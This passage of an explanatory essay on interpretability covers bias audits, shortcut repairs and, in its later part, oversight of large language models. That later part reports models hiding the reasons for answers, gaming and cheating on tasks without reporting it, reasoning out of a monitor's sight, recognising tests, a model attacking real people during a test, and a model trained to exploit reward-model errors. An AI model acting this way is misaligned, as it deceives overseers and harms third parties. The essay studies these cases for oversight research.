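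The researchers tested several possible explanations, such as differences in body mass, breast density and disease, but none came close to accounting for the result. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. The networks could still predict race after the researchers filtered the X-rays so heavily that people could no longer tell what they showed. The information also came from more than one part of the body, so covering up a region would not remove it.

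This means that a hospital cannot rule out racial bias by withholding race from the network or by checking that the heat maps highlight the lungs. Like a successful probe, however, it doesn't prove that a network trained to find pneumonia uses race. The hospital can still compare how often the network misses disease in Black and white patients, which works even if nobody discovers how the network recognises race.

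### Language models that screen job applicants

Researchers can change an applicant's apparent race in text and leave everything else the same. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took real résumés, gave language models each one under names that suggested a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

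With a simple prompt, the models showed almost no bias. The researchers then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details from Meta's page, three leading commercial models of the time offered interviews to Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than to white applicants. For Mistral Small, a model with downloadable weights, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. The largest gap in the study was 12 points. Where bias appeared, it always favoured Black over white applicants and female over male applicants. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

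Asking the commercial models to reason in writing before answering removed the bias at first, but it came back when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer who had tested one version of the prompt would therefore have learned little about how the models would respond to another.

The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had another language model review it, and neither method found any mention of race or gender. They then looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, changed its decision when the name changed. Its reasoning never mentioned race or gender in these cases either. A recruiter reading the justifications would have found only neutral-sounding reasons, but swapping the names exposed the bias without any access to the model's workings.

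Looking inside the models was useful for reducing the bias. For each layer of a model, the researchers did roughly the following:

1. Run the model on artificial examples about Black and white people, and record its internal activity as a list of numbers.
2. Average the lists for each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference gives a direction that corresponds to race.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along this direction, and find the midpoint.
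4. When the model reads a real résumé, shift its activity along this direction to the midpoint, and leave everything else alone.

The edited activity is v′ = v − (v·u − b)u, where v is the original activity, u is the direction (with length 1), and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If those averages are 4 and 2, every résumé's activity along u becomes 3. The researchers did the same for gender.

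This edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It had little effect on two of the models' scores on a general knowledge test, but it lowered another's by 1.1 percentage points and the fourth's by 3.7. The researchers tested the edit only on these four models, whose weights can be downloaded. An employer who rents a commercial model usually can't edit its internal activity.

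The edit also provided some evidence about the cause of a subtler bias. When the researchers removed names and instead mentioned an alumni group, models favoured applicants linked to the historically Black colleges Howard University or Morehouse College over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The edit greatly reduced this gap, even though the researchers had built it from examples that had nothing to do with colleges. The models were probably inferring race from the college rather than judging the college itself, which a comparison of interview rates alone could not have shown.

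### Explanations that are less reliable for some people

Explanations may also be better for some groups than for others. In *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023) studied a system that rates surgeons' stitching from video and highlights the moments that influenced its rating. They asked trained raters to mark the moments that justified a low rating, then measured how well the system's highlights matched them. A perfect match would score 1, and random highlights about 0.3.

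At the Californian hospital where the system was trained, its highlights for needle handling scored about 0.54 for surgeons operating on smaller prostates and 0.47 for those operating on larger ones. A German hospital had no such gap, and at one in Houston the highlights scored higher for surgeons operating on larger prostates. Among medical students practising on a physical model, the highlights were less reliable for men. A hospital therefore can't assume that explanations will be equally good for all its staff just because they were elsewhere.

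These scores measure how closely the system's explanations match people's, not how faithfully they reflect its calculation. Kiyasseh and colleagues don't know whether the differences harm anyone, but if the system gives some trainees worse feedback, they may learn more slowly. Training the system on the human explanations raised the overall score for needle handling from 0.49 to 0.68 at the Californian hospital and also helped the groups with the worst explanations. It helped much less with needle driving, another part of the same task.

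The researchers found these differences by comparing explanations across groups, as others had done with predictions. A company that offers explanations as a protection against bias should make the same comparison.

### Which biases each method can find

Comparing outcomes by group works well when the bias affects many people, the auditor knows who belongs to which group, and there is a good record of what should have happened. The health-care study met all three conditions. Swapping names on résumés doesn't require that record, since the right decision can't depend on the name, but someone still has to think of testing a realistic prompt.

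Inspection is more useful when there are too few cases to compare. If a readable point score penalises people with a disability that three applicants in 10,000 have, someone can see this before the bank refuses anyone, whereas the results for three people would show almost nothing. Inspection can also help in a single ambiguous case. Lee and colleagues give the example of a program that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as *el doctor*, the masculine form. Spanish requires a choice of gender, so nobody can tell from this translation alone whether the program associates doctors with men.

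Lee and colleagues imagine finding a part of the network that causes a translation program to choose the masculine form. The program is biased if that part responds to the word "doctor", but may not be if it responds to signs that the person is male. When all the doctors in the training examples are men, both explanations fit equally well, and researchers have to test other sentences to tell them apart. Current methods often can't distinguish them reliably.

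Reading a model and checking its predictions against records can both miss some biases, because the records are biased too. Suppose that 20% of released prisoners in each of two districts commit another crime, but the police catch half of them in one district and a quarter in the other. The rearrest rates are then 10% and 5%. A model that predicts arrests accurately will rate people in the first district as twice as risky, and its predictions will match the arrest records. A person who reads the model may see only that it counts previous arrests, which looks reasonable. To find the bias, someone would need another measure of crime, such as a survey of victims.

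Missing records cause a similar problem. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that privacy and non-discrimination can conflict. For example, a hospital that doesn't record race, to protect patients' privacy, can't compare a network's error rates by race. If the network reads X-rays, the hospital also can't test it by swapping a patient's name, and heat maps won't show whether it is using race. The hospital would have to start asking patients about their race, or test the network on images from a hospital that already does.

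## Once a reasoning error is found, can it be corrected?

Engineers can often make a model rely less on a shortcut once someone has identified it. Repairs work best when engineers can say exactly what the model should ignore and can retrain it. Making a model act on information it already contains is harder. In a 2026 test on language models that screen patients' messages for danger, the best method corrected only 24% of the missed cases.

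The pneumonia model was easy to edit because the effect of asthma had its own graph. A neural network has no such graph, so engineers can instead change its training data, penalise it during training for relying on a particular feature, or edit the concepts or internal activity it uses to compute its answer.

### Changing the data

If some training examples teach a model the wrong pattern, engineers can remove them and retrain. Influence functions help find these examples by estimating how much each one contributed to the model's behaviour. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) describes a robotics project that used influence functions to find harmful demonstrations and got state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original training data.

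Deleting examples doesn't help when almost all of them contain the shortcut. If nearly every smiling face in a collection has a watermark, the network needs to see smiling faces without one. A method called counterfactual knowledge distillation creates such pictures:

1. An image generator alters each picture just enough to change the network's answer.
2. An expert judges whether the correct answer has changed too.
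3. If it hasn't, the altered picture joins the training data with its original label.
4. Engineers retrain the network on the enlarged data.

Suppose the generator removes only the watermark and the network's answer switches to "not smiling". The expert can see that the person is still smiling, and so can catch the error without having suspected the watermark beforehand. But this takes a lot of work, since making four altered versions of each of 1,000 pictures leaves 4,000 for someone to judge.

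### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, changed the training procedure instead. Training normally minimises a network's loss, or error on the training data. Their loss also measures how much the network relies on inputs that someone has marked as irrelevant:

L = −Σ y log ŷ + λ₁ Σ (A × ∂(Σ log ŷ)/∂x)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term is large when the network gives the correct answer y a low probability ŷ. In the λ₁ term, A is 1 for each marked pixel and 0 for the others, and ∂/∂x is the gradient of the network's log-probabilities with respect to pixel x. If λ₁ is 1,000, a gradient of 0.1 at a marked pixel adds 1,000 × 0.1² = 10 to the loss, while the same gradient at an unmarked pixel adds nothing. The λ₂ term keeps the network's parameters θ small.

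The researchers tested this on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the square depended on the digit (180 for a 3, for example, and 80 for a 7), but in the test pictures it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level for digits without squares.

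In another experiment, marking only 50 examples, or 0.2% of the data, was enough to make a network switch from one rule to another, as long as marked examples appeared throughout training. So annotation can take little work, but someone must be able to point to the irrelevant part. This is easy for a copyright tag but impossible for the traces of race in X-rays, which nobody could locate.

The penalty also acts on an explanation, which may be unreliable. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) notes that common attribution methods can give opposite scores for inputs that look the same. A network might therefore have small gradients in the marked area of the training pictures and still rely on that area in slightly different pictures.

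Ross and colleagues suggest a method for cases where nobody knows which feature is wrong. Engineers train one network, mark the inputs it relied on most, train another that must avoid them, and repeat. An expert then compares the networks' reasons and chooses among the networks, which is easier than judging one set of reasons alone. With the digits, the second network already reached normal accuracy, even though nobody had marked the squares.

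### Are repairs better with explanations?

Engineers can also repair a network without explaining it, if they know which pictures contain the shortcut. One method, Group DRO, gives more weight during training to the groups of pictures on which the network does worst. Another retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of pictures from each group.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared these two methods with three that use explanations. They tested nine settings, most with only 800 training pictures, of which as few as eight contradicted the shortcut in a given class. This table gives the average accuracy across groups, such as smiling people with and without the watermark, for five of the settings. A network that uses only the shortcut scores about 50% in the evenly split versions:

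| Task and shortcut | Before repair | Best repair without explanations | Best repair with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces, watermark (evenly split) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, gender (unevenly split) | 76.2% | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| Tissue slides, hospital's colour cast (evenly split) | 55.3% | 72.6% | 81.3% |
| Tissue slides, hospital's colour cast (unevenly split) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.5% |
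| Follicles, a medical data set | 72.5% | 82.7% | 83.9% |

Methods that used explanations performed best in eight of the nine settings. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was best in six, but it brought no improvement on the unevenly split tissue slides. The best method in the other two resembles Ross and colleagues' penalty but applies it to a direction in the network's internal activity, so nobody has to mark pixels.

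I doubt a hospital would see gains this large. The "expert" that judged the altered pictures was another neural network, trained on data without the shortcut, and a hospital that had such a network would use that network instead. Retraining the last layer was also at a disadvantage, because in most settings it had only 32 pictures. On the Follicles data, where it had 372, it came within about a point of the best method.

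The other methods require knowing which pictures contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to identify these pictures by grouping similar heat maps, the technique that had exposed the padding around the aeroplanes. In four of the nine settings, they couldn't get usable groups, even though they knew what they were looking for.

### Concept bottleneck models

All these repairs require retraining. A concept bottleneck model lets a person correct a single decision while using the model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one to grade arthritis from knee X-rays:

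1. Radiologists label each training X-ray with ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, as well as the overall grade.
2. A neural network g learns to estimate the ten concepts from the X-ray.
3. A smaller model f learns to predict the grade from the concepts alone, so the full calculation is f(g(x)).
4. When a doctor uses the model, it displays its ten estimates. The doctor can overwrite any of them, and f recalculates the grade.

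Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grade is 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs. If the network estimates 1 for narrowing and 3 for spurs, the grade is 1.8. If a radiologist sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and changes the 3 to 0, the grade falls to 0.6.

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays, graded for arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3, to study models that first predict clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and then use them to predict the grade. The typical error was 0.42 to 0.44 for these concept models and 0.44 for an ordinary network, so using concepts did not reduce accuracy. Correcting two of the predicted concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

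In this test, a program replaced the model's predictions with values that radiologists had recorded earlier. Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to experts who edited the predictions, but no radiologist took part. Radiologists use these concepts to decide the grade, so the recorded values were bound to be very informative. A doctor using the model in a busy clinic has to notice a mistaken estimate before correcting it, and the correction will sometimes be wrong.

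Correcting a model's estimates of concepts can even make its predictions worse. In a version trained with little weight on estimating the concepts correctly, replacing the estimates with the true values slightly increased the error, because the network had learned to use the concept values to carry other information. A doctor who saw the label "bone spurs" could not have known this without testing it.

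### Deleting a concept for good

If a radiologist corrects a model's reading of one X-ray, the model can make the same mistake on the next. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six people to remove bad concepts permanently. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background usually indicated the answer. The users looked through the model's concepts and deleted those that seemed irrelevant, such as "beach" and "forest".

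The results below are for the group of photographs on which each model did worst, such as waterbirds on land. The researchers retrained only the final step of the model with fewer concepts, which describes its concepts in words. They retrained all of the other model, which uses patches of training pictures as concepts.

| | Model with 10–30 concepts | Model with 100–200 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 71.9% |
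| Concepts deleted | 13.9% | 74.4% |
| Concepts deleted, ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 72.5% |
| Concepts deleted, targeted retraining | 51.9% | 79.4% |

Deleting the concepts made the model with fewer concepts worse, probably because it had little else to rely on. Ordinary retraining helped only a little, since the background still helped predict the labels in the data. For example, after "forest" and "tree" were deleted, "bamboo" took their place, so the fault returned even though the users had identified it correctly.

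The targeted method uses the deleted concepts to weight the photographs. It trains a classifier to tell the real data from a copy with shuffled labels, in which background and bird are unrelated. If the classifier gives a photograph probability η of coming from the shuffled copy, the photograph's weight is η / (1 − η). A waterbird on grass might have an η of 0.8 and a weight of 4, while a waterbird on a beach might have an η of 0.2 and a weight of 0.25. The method also mixes images of the deleted concepts into some photographs, so that the background predicts the bird less reliably.

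This is good evidence that human inspection can improve a model more than plain retraining does, but the results for the model with fewer concepts varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 16 points. A repair can also lower average accuracy. When a language model chose the concepts to delete in a task with celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst group rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

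### Four attempts to correct a triage model

Retraining is often impractical for a hospital that doesn't have the training data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) points out that methods applied while the model is running are particularly useful in this situation. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested four such methods on language models in *Interpretability without actionability*.

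The task was triage, deciding which patients need urgent attention. A physician wrote 200 short cases, and another 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Physicians judged that 144 of the 400 described a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. A hazard counted as detected if the model's reply contained a phrase like "call 911" or "call your doctor".

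The study used two small models. Steerling-8B, a concept bottleneck language model with 33,732 medical concepts, detected 51 of the real hazards, a sensitivity (the share of real hazards detected) of 35%. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model from 2024, detected 65 (45%).

For Steerling, the researchers overwrote the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. For Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of many features, and turned up the 20 features most associated with hazards. They also shifted Qwen's internal activity directly:

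v′ = v + αd

Here v is the activity at one layer, α is the strength of the shift, and d is a direction of length 1. It points from the average activity for hazards that Qwen missed to the average for hazards that it detected. The researchers tried this at two neighbouring layers and counted it as two methods. These are the best reported results for each method. For Steerling, the table also compares setting hazard concepts to zero with setting random concepts to zero:

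| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set near their highest level in detected hazards | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
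| Qwen: shift at layer 23 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

The Steerling figures cover only the cases written by the physician. Changing random concepts did about as well as changing the relevant ones, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. The autoencoder found 3,695 features associated with hazards, yet turning up the top 20 changed nothing. Basu and colleagues suspect that later layers compensated. However, they trained the autoencoder on only these 400 cases and acknowledge that a larger sample might give better features.

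The shift at layer 23 would raise Qwen's sensitivity from 45% to 56%. That would be useful if it caused no additional false alarms, but the paper doesn't report false alarms after the shift. The researchers also ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at the same strength. At half the strength, a random direction corrected three misses and lost nine detections, so the chosen direction seems to matter.

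The edit that reduced bias in hiring worked much better. That correction was easier because it only had to remove a difference that the model should not use. Correcting a missed hazard requires getting the model to turn information into advice, which may depend on many later steps.

### How large was the gap?

Basu and colleagues argue that Qwen's internal activity contained the right answers but its output did not reflect them. A probe they trained on that activity separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. They round this to 98%, subtract Qwen's sensitivity of 45%, and report a 53-point gap between the information inside the model and its output.

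This subtraction mixes two measures. AUROC measures how well scores rank the cases, and guessing gives 50%. Sensitivity depends on how readily the model flags a case, so a model that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the 400 cases correctly, while Qwen's replies were correct for 70%, a gap of 26 points.

Some of that gap comes from how the researchers scored the replies. Qwen often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which their list of phrases didn't include. With a better list, its sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%, so Qwen had probably caught about half of the 79 hazards counted as missed. The researchers say this doesn't bias their estimates of the repairs, but I'm not convinced, because they calculated the direction d from the same faulty labels. The shift may partly have changed how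 Qwen worded its advice.

The probe may also have had an easier task than it seems. Of the cases written by the physician, 66% were hazards, compared with 6% of the real messages. A probe could do well just by recognising who wrote the text. The following calculation is not in the paper, but uses its counts. Suppose a rule calls every physician-written case a hazard and every real message harmless:

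- It is right about 132 of the 144 hazards, or 91.7%.
- It is right about 188 of the 256 harmless cases, or 73.4%.
- For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is the average of these two figures, or about 0.83.

This rule would classify 80% of the cases correctly, more than Qwen's replies did. Basu and colleagues report the probe's AUROC only for the two sources combined, so the probe may have relied partly on the source.

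However, the source can't explain the whole result. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 ways to pair a hazard with a harmless case, and an AUROC of 0.982 means the probe ranks about 660 of them wrongly. Even if all 660 were among the 8,976 pairs in which the physician wrote both cases, the probe would rank about 93% of those pairs correctly. For the real messages, which had only 12 hazards, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 71%, so the probe's performance on real patients is much less certain than the headline figure suggests.

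The probe also probably didn't measure what Qwen "knows". A probe on the first layer already had an AUROC of 0.96, so most of the information must have been in the words of the message. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses this information. The researchers suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that sends suspicious cases to a human. This seems more promising than their attempts to steer the model, but it needs testing on many more real messages.

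Larger models also sometimes fail to act on correct reasoning, but less often. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested leading models on cancer treatment decisions. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the written reasoning included the correct next step but the final decision didn't follow it. The model with the lowest rate was just more likely to commit to some action, often a wrong one.

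### What an interpretation must do to guide a repair

Lee and colleagues argue that an interpretation must meet three standards before people can rely on it. It must be falsifiable, meaning an experiment could show it is wrong. It must be reproducible, meaning the same mechanism appears in repeated runs and on slightly different inputs. It must also be predictive, meaning people can use it to predict how the model will behave in untested situations.

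The triage study shows why falsifiability matters. Random concepts did just as well as the 20 that had seemed to control Steerling's detection of hazards. Reproducibility is a problem for sparse autoencoders. Lee and colleagues describe one that found a feature for refusing requests in chat conversations, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. A repair that relied on it would have worked only in chats.

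They rate four families of methods against these standards, and none meets all three. They rate concept bottleneck models as falsifiable but not predictive, and probes as clearly passing only on reproducibility. These ratings are judgements, not experimental results. The standards are also very strict, since a doctor could reasonably use a repair that works in one hospital even if nobody can predict how it would work elsewhere.

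Orgad and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that paper, would judge interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible. They want researchers to say precisely what someone should do with a finding, and to test whether doing it helps. A proposed repair should work on other models, leave unrelated behaviour alone, and beat simpler methods such as rewriting the prompt or fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples). They don't think all research has to be useful immediately.

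The most important of these demands is probably comparison with simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steer language models better than interpretability methods do. If adding a sentence to the prompt fixes the problem, a hospital has no reason to edit the model's internal activity.

Prompting isn't always dependable either. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) used 1,248 variants of emergency triage cases to test whether models follow an instruction about which kind of mistake to avoid most. More capable models generally followed it better. All the Claude models shifted their decisions in the right direction, but usually by less than the instruction called for.

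Interpretability may be more useful when it guides further training. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used probes on a model's internal activity to reward it for retracting or correcting false statements. This training, combined with choosing the best of 32 attempts, reduced false statements by 58%. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the model making fewer false statements in the first place and 48 came from the corrections it added to its answers.

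## Does the argument hold for large language models?

The case for inspecting a model's internals is stronger for large language models, but doing so thoroughly is much harder. These models accept almost any text, so nobody can come close to listing all the ways they might fail. The reasoning they write out looks like an explanation but often omits what decided the answer. The newest models can also frequently distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Inspecting internal activity has helped auditors find both deliberately planted problems and real ones, but nobody has used it to show that a large model is free of problems.

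### More prompts than anyone could test

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and then to follow instructions. It reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible prompts of 100 tokens. The earlier medical model had about a billion possible inputs. Most of the prompts are gibberish, but people keep sending sensible ones that no tester thought of.

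Companies also use language models as agents, which work through long tasks by running programs, searching files and sending messages. Each step changes the situation the model faces in the next. Failure is also hard to define, because an agent can complete its task in a way nobody authorised. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release, writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee such systems will always behave as intended.

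Doshi-Velez and Kim's premise about incomplete lists therefore applies even more clearly to large language models than to a self-driving car. It is harder to say where a trustworthy explanation could come from.

### Written reasoning that omits the reason

Many language models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. If this passage accurately described the model's calculation, anyone could check the model's reasons by reading it.

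Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave two models multiple-choice questions, preceded by a few worked examples. In one version, they reordered the options so that the right answer in every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often and wrote arguments for it. One question asked whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Normally, a model wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football, and answered "plausible". When the examples favoured the other answer, it wrote that "the eighteen" probably referred to American football or golf.

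Biases like this one lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned what had biased it.

Developers have since trained models to reason at length, which might have fixed the problem. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, checked two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025):

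1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option, and correct for switches that would have happened by chance.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions using the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the hint was worded as information obtained through unauthorised access, Claude mentioned it in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

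A low rate of mention can still be useful if a fault recurs. If a model has a 25% chance of mentioning the fault in each case, independently of the others, it has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of mentioning it at least once in ten cases. But models almost never mention some faults. Chen and colleagues also trained models in six settings where an illegitimate trick earned a high score. The models learned to use the trick more than 99% of the time, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. At a 2% rate, someone reading ten cases would have only an 18% chance of seeing the trick mentioned.

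AISI tested models for cheating, which means completing a task by unintended or unauthorised means, and every model tried to cheat. The models did not reliably report the cheating when asked, and their chains of thought often did not discuss it. In the hiring experiment, the models' written reasoning likewise never mentioned race.

### How much a model can work out without writing

Written reasoning is likely to be more informative on difficult tasks. A model can use a hint about a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, because the hint takes no working out. On a long problem, a model may need to write down intermediate results, as a person does in long division. A reader would then see at least part of the calculation that produced the answer.

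The protection this gives depends on what the model can do without written working, which AISI has tested with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Both times are estimates, but the increase is very large.

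Other tests had similar results. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. According to the news report, AISI gave no figure for how often this happens in ordinary use.

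This evidence shows that a chain of thought with no visible problems rules out less than it did a year earlier, because models can do more of their reasoning outside it, though not that the newest models' written reasoning is usually wrong. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers anticipated.

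### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

This undermines the statistical argument for testing. The earlier bound of 1% from 300 clean test cases holds only if those cases are a fair sample of the inputs the model will receive. If the model identifies 96% of them as likely tests, only 12 others remain. In the worst case, its behaviour in the 288 identified cases is no guide to how it behaves when it does not identify the input as a likely test. The 12 clean cases would then show only that the failure rate is below about 22%, and they may be unusual in other ways too.

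A crash-avoidance network doesn't have this problem, because it can tell a simulated aircraft from a real one only by its position and speed. Testers can make a language model's test more realistic, but they can't easily be sure they have removed every clue that it is a test.

*Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, describes two ways safety testing could fail. A model might perform below its ability in a test of dangerous skills, leading its developer to release it without adequate safeguards. Or it might appear cooperative in testing and behave differently once a company has given it access to critical systems.

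The 22% figure assumes that a model's behavior changes completely when it suspects a test, but suspicion matters only to the extent that it changes behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticizes Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2 for not estimating the size of this change. The report does include a related measurement. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a second model scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

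The awareness seems to have affected the model's behavior in over 40% of the audit. But as cheema points out, readers can't tell from this whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

Access to a model's internals lets testers investigate whether it behaves differently when it recognises an artificial scenario. In its 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition and reran some of its tests. Certain kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The experiment can't prove that the altered model behaves as the ordinary one would in real use, because the edit may affect other things too. But testers couldn't have run it with access only to the model's replies.

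Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real situations as tests. During an AISI test of hacking skills in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

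Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's chain of thought contains the claim that nothing is real. A tester who read "these people are simulated" there might otherwise have dismissed the attack as harmless play.

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), which drew partly on 25 expert interviews, AISI judged that existing oversight largely worked for the systems of the time. It left open how far alignment tests could be relied on.

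### Four teams look for a hidden objective

If a model's replies and written reasoning can both mislead, we need evidence that inspecting its internals works better. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this unusually directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a Claude model to pursue an objective its users would not want, then asked four teams who knew nothing about the objective to find out what was wrong with the model.

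The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The finished model put chocolate into recipes where it didn't belong. It also exploited errors it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a set of habits.

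Three teams had the model's parameters and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

The auditors had days to look for a fault, whereas the clinicians in earlier experiments had minutes. But the result doesn't show how much inspecting the model's parameters helped, because the successful teams also had the training data, and searching it for documents about reward models was a powerful advantage. Only the fourth team had neither, so its failure may have been bad luck. Access of some kind still seems to have helped a great deal, and an outside auditor who gets neither the parameters nor the data is in the same position as the fourth team.

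One of the tools the teams used was the sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that later failed to correct the triage model. The activity x at one layer of a language model is a list of thousands of numbers, which mean little to a reader. A sparse autoencoder approximates it as a sum,

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

in which each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature for the text in question. Training minimises

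‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, with every fᵢ ≥ 0.

The first term penalises a poor approximation. The second penalises every active feature, so a given piece of text activates only a few. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most and try to name what they have in common. In the audit, features connected with descriptions of reward models' errors were active when the model behaved oddly, which gave the auditors something to search for.

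Anthropic reported in its *Transformer Circuits Thread* in October 2023 that this method had extracted many interpretable features from a single-layer language model. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers could apply it to models with billions of parameters. But the approximation is never exact, and what it leaves out could matter. A feature's name is also only a researcher's guess based on examples.

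### Turning internal activity into sentences

A newer tool makes the activity easier to read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the language model they want to study. The first copy learns to describe a piece of internal activity in words, and the second learns to reconstruct the original numbers from that description alone. The researchers reward both copies for accurate reconstruction, which is possible only if the description carries a lot of information about the activity.

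They tested the tool on a benchmark in which AI agents, standing in for human auditors, investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with these descriptions did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data. These results address the main doubt about the four-team exercise, at least for planted faults.

The descriptions may still be wrong. Training does not directly reward them for being true, and two copies of the same model could in principle pass information through odd phrasing that a human reader would misunderstand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, such as changing the prompt to see whether the behaviour changed as the description implied. A description that passes such a check is much better evidence than one that only sounds plausible.

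### What developers use internal evidence for

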